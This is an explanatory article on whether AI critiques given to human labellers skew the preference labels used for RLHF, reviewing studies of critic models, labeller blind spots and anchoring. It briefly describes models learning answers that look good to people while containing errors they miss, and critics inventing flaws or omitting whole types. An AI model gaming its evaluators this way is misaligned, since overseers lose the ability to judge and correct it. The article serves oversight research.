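# Do AI critiques skew the preference labels they help people make?

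## How critique-assisted labels are made and what could go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI language models on people's judgements of their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that a language model fresh from its initial training tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful and biased ones. Developers therefore collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers, fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and use its scores to train the language model further. They can also give the people comparing answers a critique from another AI model that points out flaws. A critique covers some flaws and omits others, and if this selection skews people's judgements, it can skew the trained model too.

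### From two answers to a score

A preference label records which of two AI answers a person, called the labeller, judged better. The labeller reads a request and both answers, then marks a choice, often on a scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice between the two answers before training. The chosen answer may be wrong, because the labeller only compares it with the other answer, and both may be wrong. Lambert estimates that a human label cost a dollar or more in 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, which gives developers a reason to ration labellers' time.

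Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds up each customer's orders for a given month and can save the result as a spreadsheet. Answer A gets the totals right but has no save option. Answer B has the save option, but it stops counting at the start of the month's last day, so its totals omit that day's orders. B runs without an error message and its figures look plausible. Most users would be better off with A, because they would notice the missing option within a minute and ask for it, whereas B's low totals could go into invoices before anyone checked them. But a labeller who tries both functions on three orders from the middle of the month will probably choose B, because only B will seem to do everything the user asked.

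A single label settles little. Developers collect a great many, running to millions at OpenAI according to Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, and use them to build a reward model: a model trained on preference labels to score answers, whose scores then guide the training of another model. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

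$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. The chance that a labeller prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The more consistently labellers reject answers with a particular defect, the more the reward model penalizes that defect.

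The label does not record why labellers preferred an answer. If they choose B, it shows the two answers and which one won, but does not mention a save option. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic weakness of Bradley–Terry training, because the data do not show which qualities decided a choice or how much each one counted. The model has to infer both from patterns across similar pairs. A reason that recurs across thousands of pairs therefore affects the scores, whether or not it is a good one. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, learn from the same labels without a separate reward model, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* extends nearly all of its analysis to them.

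### Why developers add a critic

Labellers can only penalise errors they notice. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may therefore learn to give answers that look good to people but contain errors people systematically miss. This problem gets worse as models improve. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's mistakes became subtler as it became more accurate, and its trainers found them harder to spot.

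A critic is an AI model that writes comments on the flaws in an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, OpenAI's CriticGPT. It quotes passages from the answer, usually several per critique, and comments on what is wrong with each. An assisted label is a preference label or rating from a person who could see a critic's comments. The case for assisted labels rests largely on experiments like those in the paper, in which critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did.

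For example, a critic might read the two order functions and comment that A lacks the save option, but not mention B's date error. The missing option is then a cued flaw, meaning one that the critique mentions, and the date error is an uncued flaw.

No critic lists every flaw, because it fails to detect some and may detect others without putting them into words. OpenAI found in 2022 that its models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at explaining the flaw, and larger models did not appear to close the gap. Developers also limit critiques on purpose. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to mention any given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and invented problems. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

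The format of the comments also matters. OpenAI acknowledged that its work on CriticGPT dealt with errors that can be pointed to in one place, not errors spread across an answer. A critic of that design might do better on B's faulty date comparison, which is on a single line, than on A's missing option, since there is no line to comment on. A different critic could therefore reverse the result in the example. A critic's omissions are a problem for training because they tend to depend on the type of flaw, such as missing content or bad reasoning, and so repeat from one answer to the next.

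McAleese and colleagues warned that critics can remove some human biases but may introduce others, and that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance". They did not test this because it was too expensive to train one model with critic-assisted labels and another without, and compare them. Instead, they measured bug-finding and assumed that better bug-finding would produce a better model. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, but consistent ones do not. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisier but less biased than AI-generated data. Assisted labels could plausibly fall in between. A critique that reminds every labeller of the same flaw makes them agree more often, but it also biases them all in the same direction.

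### Four ways a critique can change a label

More labellers choose B when they can see the critique. This could happen in four ways, and the label alone is not enough to distinguish them.

Added detection is the rise in how often labellers notice a flaw because the critique names it. Suppose 60 in 100 labellers notice unaided that A has no save option, and 90 in 100 notice it with the critique. The extra 30 have learned something true and nobody holds a false belief, but B wins more often than before because labellers got no similar help with B's date error.

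Reduced own search is the drop, caused by having a critique to read, in how often labellers find flaws that the critique leaves out. Suppose 40 in 100 unaided labellers find the date error, but only 30 in 100 do when they have a critique that doesn't mention it. The assisted labellers may have spent their time checking the critic's comment, or assumed that its short list of problems was complete. An experimenter can detect this loss only by comparing them with labellers who had no critique, because assisted labellers who missed the error will sincerely report that they saw nothing wrong with the dates.

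A critic can also be mistaken. It might wrongly report that A crashes on an empty list of orders, and a labeller who believes this will mark A down for a defect it doesn't have. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a model's hallucinated criticisms. Checking each comment more carefully would guard against this, but it wouldn't help with the date error, because there is no comment to check.

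Finally, a critique can change how much a flaw matters to the labeller without changing which flaws they notice. For example, a labeller might have spotted both flaws unaided and considered the missing save option minor. If the critique opens with the missing option and describes it confidently, the labeller may come to treat it as the main point of comparison. To detect this change, a study would need to ask labellers how serious each flaw seemed, not only which flaws they saw.

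### More accurate on average, less balanced

With the same invented figures, labels can improve overall while becoming more lopsided. In some pairs, one answer is sound and the other has a single flaw. We assume that missing features and logic errors are equally common in these pairs, and that a labeller who misses the flaw picks at random. In pairs like A and B, each answer has one flaw. For these, we assume that noticing one flaw does not affect the chance of noticing the other, and that a labeller who notices both makes the correct choice, A.

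| Type of pair | Correct labels without critique | Correct labels with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature against a sound answer | 80% | 95% |
| Logic error against a sound answer | 70% | 65% |
| Missing feature against logic error (A against B) | 52% | 34% |
| All pairs, if one in ten resembles A against B | 73% | 75% |

The bottom row shows that the critic helps on average. But labellers using it penalise missing features far more reliably than logic errors, and when one answer has a missing feature and the other has a logic error, they choose the worse answer about two times in three. A reward model fitted to these labels would tend to learn the same ordering. Even if labellers searched as carefully as before and still found 40% of logic errors themselves, A's share would fall from 52% to 43% because of the extra flaws the critic points out.

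Averages can also hide a different harm, over-reliance. Sophie Bridgers, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that raters may be more accurate overall with an AI fact-checking assistant but less accurate than they would be alone when the assistant is wrong. Researchers can detect this by separating the assistant's correct advice from its incorrect advice. In the coding example, every comment the critic makes is true, so they have to sort the labels by flaw type instead.

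### What "overweight" is measured against

Whether a reward model gives a flaw too much weight depends on the standard of comparison. Labels made without critiques are a poor standard. A better one is the harm each flaw does to the person who would use the answer. By that standard, a reward model overweights missing features if it penalises them more, relative to logic errors, than their harm justifies. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a formal version of this ideal, in which an answer's score is the sum of its qualities, each multiplied by its "true weight".

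Unaided labels also fall short of that standard. Sodhi and colleagues developed a method for translating a reward model's scores into readable grading criteria and applied it to several of OpenAI's reward models. One, trained on preferences from a population similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, gave concrete deliverables more weight than accuracy. In the extracted criteria, they were "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Another, trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked, gave a higher score to a page with broken buttons because its layout was stronger. Sodhi and colleagues don't attribute these preferences to critics. People seem to reward visible completeness without any prompting, so an assisted label can differ from the unaided one and be closer to the truth. For example, a critic that identified B's date error would correct many labels by moving them from B to A.

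Establishing how serious a flaw is is harder than collecting a label. The date error is serious in a billing system but hardly matters in a classroom exercise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that labellers make preference judgements under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable labellers may disagree. An experimenter can estimate how serious each flaw is by telling experts about both and giving them time to consider how someone would use the code. The experts will not agree on every pair, but few would consider a missing save option worse than wrong invoices.

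### What laboratories have disclosed

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of preference labels are made with the help of AI critiques. The clearest public statement is from June 2024, when OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline. OpenAI has not disclosed how far it got or whether its labellers see critiques today.

More is known about AI raters, models that judge answers in a person's place. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that one of the two main approaches to alignment training now in use rewards a model's actions when they fit a preference model, a written specification or a "constitution" of principles, with the evaluation "usually by AI". AI evaluation leaves fewer judgements for assisted people to distort, but a skew in human labels could still enter through the preference model if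 those labels helped to train it.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, but does not mention in that passage whether they see AI critiques. The newsletter The Batch, in *Behold Mythos!*, lists the training data and methods of two other Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records that Google names human preference data among its training materials, but marks its methods of acquiring data as not disclosed. *Gemma* (2024), an older document, outlines the process. Human raters compared pairs, and Google fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model "similarly to Gemini" and used an automatic rater for checks.

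Google DeepMind has also studied assisted raters, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes rater assistance, in which a person judges with an AI's help, from hybridization, in which people and an AI rate separately and a rule, such as one based on the AI's confidence, decides whose rating counts. The raters came from the recruitment platform Prolific and checked facts instead of choosing between answers, so the study is not evidence of how Google labels its own training data.

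Published recipes for open models give slightly more detail. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on human preference pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined human and AI labelling. Its AI raters used the human annotators' guideline with the sentences about using language models removed. The human annotators evidently had instructions on using such models, but this does not show that they read critiques before choosing.

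In a survey of the field last revised in November 2026, Lambert reports that AI feedback has become a default method and costs less than a cent per judgement, but has not fully replaced human data. Companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage, which may explain why they publish so little about it. Specialised critic and judge models rarely appear in documented training recipes. Lambert also notes that there is little research on how small changes to a labelling interface affect the people who use it, and adding a panel of AI-written criticism is a larger change.

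## The case that critiques improve labels overall

People who label without critiques still produce skewed labels, because they notice some flaws more easily than others. They penalise visible defects too much and hidden ones too little. On one view, critics correct more labels than they distort, because they find many of the flaws that people miss. There is good evidence that unaided labels are skewed and strong evidence that critics help people find flaws, but much less evidence that critics help people choose the better of two answers.

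### What unaided labellers miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well a single score for overall quality reflects the errors in an answer. One group of crowdworkers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, ignoring a formatting instruction or stating something false. A second group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models.

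The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's rating. Refusals lowered it most. False statements and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

A second experiment in the paper suggests that labellers missed many of the false statements. If they had noticed them and not minded, a critic that pointed them out would change little. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. In answers written in the models' ordinary style, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers in 20.3%. When the researchers had told the models to write authoritatively, the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%. Crowdworkers marked formatting errors more often than the researchers did, at least in the ordinary style, where they marked them in 3.2% of answers and the researchers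 in none.

The researchers' own percentages rest on roughly sixty answers each, and they knew what they were testing, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. But it is too wide to be an accident of sampling. The cause is probably how much effort the crowdworkers put in. The instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60 pence per pair of answers and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. That is long enough for anyone to notice a refusal, but few people could check a page of product claims that quickly.

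Confident writing made the problem worse, and labellers also liked it. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Training on human preferences may also make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

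The case for critiques starts from these results. If labellers miss most factual errors, a critic that reports even half of them could remove a large bias. It would have to distort the labels considerably in other ways to make them worse overall.

Another finding both supports and complicates this view. Crowdworkers who checked an answer for errors before scoring its overall quality gave scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen a list of errors to look for. Hosking and colleagues interpret this as priming, in which looking for particular errors makes people give them more weight. Part of the effect may arise simply because people tend to score an answer lower when they believe it contains an error, and the comparison scores came from different people, who may not have noticed that error. If priming is real, a critic would increase the weight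 that labels give to whatever it concentrates on, such as false statements or missing content.

### Critiques of summaries

Some of the earliest direct evidence on critics comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries and measured whether its comments helped labellers find flaws. The model was far weaker than current ones, so the results are a poor estimate of what critics can do now.

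The passages were at most a few thousand words long, and each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. For each question, the researchers obtained one summary from the model that wrote the critiques and two from the same person, one written honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Labellers reviewed each kind of summary with or without critiques, which made six conditions. Six labellers worked on each question, one per condition, and none had read the passage before.

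The labellers had to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could, taking as long as they needed, and rate it from 1 to 7. Those in the assisted conditions saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, with the ones it scored as most helpful first. They could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
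|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries that drew any criticism | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Criticisms of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. A labeller who accepted every comment would also report more flaws, so the row on validity matters most for this view. The person who wrote each misleading summary judged whether other labellers' criticisms of it were valid, and the share judged valid hardly changed with assistance. The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the ones people wrote unaided. Criticisms that were both valid and novel rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, a difference about as large as the margins of error.

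This check is limited in what it can prove. Summaries have no answer key, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criticisms found with assistance were trivial. When two labellers ranked critiques by helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time. The model also learned to write critiques from the same pool of labellers it was assisting, so it may have reproduced their idea of a flaw.

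An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of critiques. Labellers reported 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. If the danger is in what critiques leave out, showing more of them may reduce it, and here labellers took about six minutes however many they saw.

With critiques, labellers found more flaws in every category and at every level of severity. Among categories, the largest increase was in coverage flaws, where the summary left out relevant information, and most of the model's critiques were also about coverage. Labellers found modestly more inaccuracies. By severity, the largest increase was in minor flaws.

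A sceptic might worry that detection rose most for the type of flaw the critic mentioned most, but this is also compatible with a real improvement. Missing information may have been the most common flaw in these summaries and the one labellers overlooked most often. The researchers would have needed to know how many flaws of each type the summaries contained to tell whether the critic corrected an imbalance or created one. The totals also don't show whether labellers searched less on their own, because most of the criticisms in the assisted conditions came from the model.

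The result also does not fit well with Hosking and colleagues' findings. Their crowdworkers needed the most help with false statements, but this critic mostly helped with omissions. The tasks were different, and a critic built for fact-checking would behave differently. Still, a general tendency among labellers to miss factual errors supports using critics that find those errors, and only indirectly supports using critics in general.

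### Bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tried a more capable critic, CriticGPT, on a harder task. They relied heavily on planted flaws, which are defects deliberately added to an answer so that experimenters know they are there. Contractors added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. A second set of code contained natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and a labeller had already caught.

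The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. Half reported at least five years of Python experience, and the median review took about fifty minutes. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. In the assisted condition, reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own.

Assisted reviewers wrote comprehensive reviews much more often than unaided reviewers did, meaning reviews that left out no clear and severe problem. On the natural errors, raters who did not know where each review came from preferred the assisted reviews in 60.4% of comparisons. The researchers found that unaided reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library.

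People often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. As a result, the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's unedited critiques, but they contained fewer invented bugs. They still contained more than the reviews people wrote alone.

A critic that catches more real bugs also tends to invent more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off in CriticGPT by changing how strongly they favoured longer critiques. People working with CriticGPT combined thoroughness and accuracy better than any version of it did alone. This supports the case for critiques on one important risk, because it suggests that labellers can remove many of a critic's false claims before those claims affect a label.

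It gives less reassurance about what critics omit. If reviewers mostly keep or delete comments and seldom add any, a flaw the critic leaves out will usually be missing from the finished review. Perhaps there was often nothing serious left to add, but the paper also reports that critics can omit whole types of flaw. CriticGPT's final step was a search that generated many candidate critiques and picked the best. A version without this step did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs it trained on. The search step made critiques longer and improved performance on both sets.

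The researchers therefore had concrete evidence from their own work for their warning that critics may introduce new consistent biases. Reviewers rewarded the critic for finding the kinds of bug that contractors had chosen to plant, so it became better at finding those and mentioned others less often. Labellers who relied on such a critic would have repeatedly received help with the same kinds of error.

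### Answers that a labeller had rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most had nothing to do with programming. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

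The 24% figure comes only from answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the answers behind the 6% figure were not selected that way. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that critiques quadruple the rate at which people catch missed errors.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that second reviewers without critiques would downgrade 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers. The critic reports problems in 20 of the 100, including 5 of the 6 that reviewers would have downgraded anyway. Reviewers who looked only at those 20, still without critiques, would downgrade 25% of them. The rate would rise from 6% to 25% because the critic is good at choosing which answers deserve a second look, not because of its comments.

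The improvement in labels probably comes partly from the critic's comments and partly from its selection of answers, because a specific comment about a hidden error ought to help the person checking it. To measure how much the comments helped, the researchers would have had to take the answers the critic selected and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

The figure supports the view in two more modest ways. A critic can direct expensive human attention to answers that the original labeller probably misjudged, which is useful however its comments affect the reader. In about three-quarters of the cases, contractors read a critique that reported a problem and did not conclude that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Some of those problems were presumably real but minor, but contractors who simply deferred to the critic would have downgraded far more answers.

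### Choosing between two answers

In most of these experiments people reviewed one answer at a time, but a preference label compares two. If critiques lowered the rating of every summary by 0.7 points, the average drop for model-written summaries in 2022, labellers would still choose the same winner in every pair, and the critiques would have no effect on a reward model trained on those choices. Critiques change a preference label only when they change the labeller's opinion of one answer more than the other. An average fall in ratings doesn't show how often that happens or whether the new labels are better.

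Saunders and colleagues first showed critiques to labellers who were choosing between answers, and treated the combined judgement of five unaided labellers as the correct choice. Critiques written by people made a single labeller significantly more accurate by this measure. Critiques written by the model produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance, although assisted labellers worked faster. Detecting any effect took a great deal of labelling, so the researchers switched from comparisons to asking labellers to write criticisms, where they expected the benefit to be easiest to measure.

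This test can count a correct change as a mistake. If all five unaided labellers miss a false statement and a critique points it out to a sixth, the sixth is right to change their choice, but the test marks the change as wrong. Using five labellers reduces the effect of individual carelessness, but it doesn't correct errors they all make, and catching those errors is the main reason for having a critic. However, human-written critiques did show a benefit on the same test, so it can detect one. Labellers also rated the model's critiques as less helpful than people's, which probably explains part of the difference in test results.

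McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem by using competitive programming tasks, where automated tests establish which solution is correct. Contractors saw pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to decide which solution had passed and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly.

The researchers suspected that the test was unfair to the critic. They had to generate a great many solutions to find pairs that were difficult enough for people, and a critic with only one attempt at each could not find the bugs that remained. They used an early critic of about GPT-4's size, without the search step, and expected the test to be more informative once critics improved. Models have since become far better at programming, so a current critic might well pass it.

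In both papers, critics clearly helped people find flaws. The researchers also tried the task that most resembles preference labelling, and there the critic's benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither result shows that critiques made choices worse. But the argument that finding more flaws leads to better preference labels relies on a step that these experiments tested and did not confirm.

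### When the assistant gives wrong advice

A recent study of legal work gives better evidence for this view's central claim, that assistance helps more often than it harms. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which a court rules for the party that sued because the other side never responded. They worked with staff of the Superior Court of Los Angeles County to build an assistant for reviewing these cases, which came from companies that buy consumer debts and sue to collect them. The court must check each request against a list of legal requirements, and its attorneys have about four minutes per case.

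The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student attended an 80-minute training session and then reviewed twelve cases, with up to ten minutes for each. For every requirement, the assistant stated whether the case satisfied it and quoted the relevant passages from the court files. Three trained annotators had independently reviewed each case, and their majority answers were treated as correct.

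Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. When the assistant was wrong, they caught most of its mistakes but tended to do worse than unaided students on the same cases, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. They lost less accuracy this way than they gained from the assistant's correct advice, mainly because the assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, its wrong advice would have to cause errors at more than nine times the rate at which its right advice prevents them before people would be better off alone.

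Students with the assistant were also more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the advantage was not statistically significant.

Worledge and colleagues report results for each requirement, which show how evenly the benefit was spread. Five requirements had at least one defective case.

| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Accuracy, unaided → assisted | Defects caught, unaided → assisted |
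|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 78% → 88% | 91% → 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% → 92% | 68% → 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% → 91% | 61% → 94% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% → 95% | 79% → 86% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% → 93% | 50% → 50% |

Accuracy improved on every requirement, as this view would predict, and much of the gain came from students no longer rejecting sound cases. The share of defects they caught changed much less evenly. Without help, students were slightly better at catching faulty addresses than mismatched amounts. With help, they caught nearly all of the mismatched amounts but no more of the faulty addresses than before. A model trained on the assisted decisions would therefore get a much more reliable signal about mismatched amounts than about faulty addresses,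 even though accuracy had improved on both.

The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The figure for addresses fell by only one review, and Worledge and colleagues warn against reading much into these rates. The table does show that, in real data, relative detection can change while overall results improve, and that the average would not reveal the change.

This assistant also gave a verdict on every requirement, whereas a critic can leave flaws unmentioned. Students in both groups worked through the same complete list. The study is good evidence that people can benefit from an assistant that sometimes gives bad advice, but it provides little evidence about one that gives good advice on some flaws and none on others.

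### The missing evidence

To show that critics correct labels more than they distort them, researchers would need to report, for each type of flaw, how many flaws were present and what share people caught with and without critiques. Saunders and colleagues sorted the flaws that labellers found into categories but did not know how many there were to find. McAleese and colleagues knew which bugs they had planted but reported detection rates overall rather than by type. As in the example of the two order functions, a critic can raise the overall rate while helping far more with minor omissions than with serious errors of logic.

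Supporters of this view could reply that the standard is too demanding, since nobody asks unaided labels to meet it. That is partly fair. Crowdworkers missed enough factual errors that a developer choosing today between labels made with and without a competent critic has some reason to prefer the critic. The reason is strongest for tasks where unaided labellers do badly and the critic is known to be good at finding the flaws they miss. It is weaker where labellers are already competent and the critic mainly adds small complaints.

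McAleese and colleagues also did not train a model on assisted labels. The nearest published case is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose human annotators could consult search engines and AI models but had to make the final judgement themselves. They had to use a search engine for questions of fact, and to check code they had an AI model run it. The project used their labels to guide AI raters, which labelled far more pairs, and to choose between versions of the reward model. One of the project's reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

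This shows that human labels made with AI help can contribute to a strong reward model. The project also reports that its tests confirmed the importance of its annotation protocol, which permitted this help. But the protocol also required web searches for questions of fact and set rules for each type of task, so its value can't be credited to AI help alone. The annotators were also free to ask an AI model about whatever they chose, which is different from reading a list of flaws that a critic has selected. Finally, the project chose between versions of its reward model by how well they agreed with the assisted labels. That step could not have revealed a skew in the labels, because a version that had learned the skew would have agreed with them more closely.

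## The case that labellers adopt the assistant's judgements

One view is that labellers adopt the assistant's judgement without fully checking it, so their labels partly reflect its opinions. Supporters of critiques assume instead that labellers treat a critic's comment as a lead, check it and then make up their own minds. Most of the evidence comes from projects in which an AI proposes a label and a person confirms or changes it. In several of these projects, the labels moved a long way towards the AI's proposals. It is less clear how much of that movement was a mistake, or how much of it would occur with a critique, which comments on flaws without naming a winner.

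### Checking an answer that is already there

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a value or answer they saw first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974.

Survey researchers know the problem from their own work. When people describe their jobs in their own words, a clerk gives each description a code from a standard list, and a second clerk may check the result. In dependent verification, the second clerk sees the first clerk's code and decides whether it is right. The alternative is for the second clerk to code the description afresh and compare the two codes afterwards. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, argue that a person reviewing an AI's suggestion is doing dependent verification. They take over four principles, set out by Lyberg and colleagues in 2012, that explain why a checker may let a wrong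 answer stand:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept an answer without examining it fully.
- They use rules of thumb instead of assessing every case on its merits.
- Liking or trusting the source can outweigh their reasoning about the case.
- They expect the source to work logically, so they rely on it even when it has made an error.

All four could apply to a critique. In the earlier example of the two order functions, the critic comments on A's missing save option but not on B's date error. A labeller who expects the critic to work logically may assume that it examined both functions in the same way and found nothing wrong with B.

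### A change in the mix of labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how far suggestions can change annotators' labels in an experiment with 410 people from Prolific. The annotators mainly worked on 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes in these conversations, such as the influence of employers or mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

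One group worked without suggestions. Three others saw labels proposed by GPT-4. The first of these saw them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
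| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score, with people's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the labels in the answer key and adds few others. GPT-4's score rose between the two columns because the people who produced the answer key had seen its answers first, not because the model had improved. Meta's Llama 3.1 gained about as much when people had seen its suggestions instead.

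The last row matters most for preference labels. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. With the plain list of suggestions, it was nearly five times as common and tied for second place with "Getting back to normal". Anyone using the assisted labels to study people's motives would have reached a different conclusion. The change was also uneven across the 20 labels. GPT-4's F1 score for health education by community organisations rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

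The increases that Schroeder and colleagues found were far from equal. If labellers respond to critiques in the same way, a critic that often mentions missing content could make that complaint several times more common without changing how often labellers report faulty reasoning. That could change the balance between types of flaw that a reward model learns, whereas the balance might survive if reports of every type rose in the same proportion.

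Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. People with suggestions spent longer on each excerpt, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels compared with 54 without, although some of the extra time went on an added question about the suggestions' usefulness. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than people without suggestions. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce the overlap, which was above 80% in all three forms.

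The obvious objection is that the task was subjective. Perhaps 15 more excerpts really did mention data, and crowdworkers with 20 labels to consider had overlooked them. The suggestions would then have improved detection, as supporters of critiques would expect. Schroeder and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the excerpts have no answer key, and they acknowledge that it is hard to say whose reading is more correct. A study could test this by giving two groups different suggestions for the same items. The groups should produce much the same labels if suggestions only help people see what is there, but each group's labels should resemble its own suggestions if people adopt what they see.

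### Trained annotators and a common rulebook

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had run this kind of test on grammar. A parser is a program that works out the structure of a sentence, marking which word each word depends on and how. People who annotate sentences for parsers follow detailed guidelines, so their choices depend much less on taste than those of people labelling conversations. The annotators were also much better trained than casual crowdworkers. They were five MIT students with majors or minors in linguistics, who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating, three of them full-time.

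The researchers prepared three sets of annotations for 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For the first set, one student annotated each sentence from scratch and another corrected the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of two different parsers, Turbo and RBG. The correctors did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotations. The form also required them to explicitly approve or change the annotation of each word, so that they could not skip one by accident.

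Berzak and colleagues then scored the parsers' original output against each corrected version. The scores below give the percentage of words for which a parser got both the connection and its type right.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, corrected by a student | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected by a student | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected by a student | 84.4 | 87.9 |

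Students corrected the output of two parsers, and each corrected set became an answer key for scoring both parsers. Each parser beat the other on the key made from its own output, although the two scored equally well on a key based on human annotations. If the parsers' output had only helped the students see the correct analysis, neither key should have favoured its source. Both did, which is strong evidence of anchoring. Trust in AI cannot explain the result, because the students did not know they were correcting a program's output.

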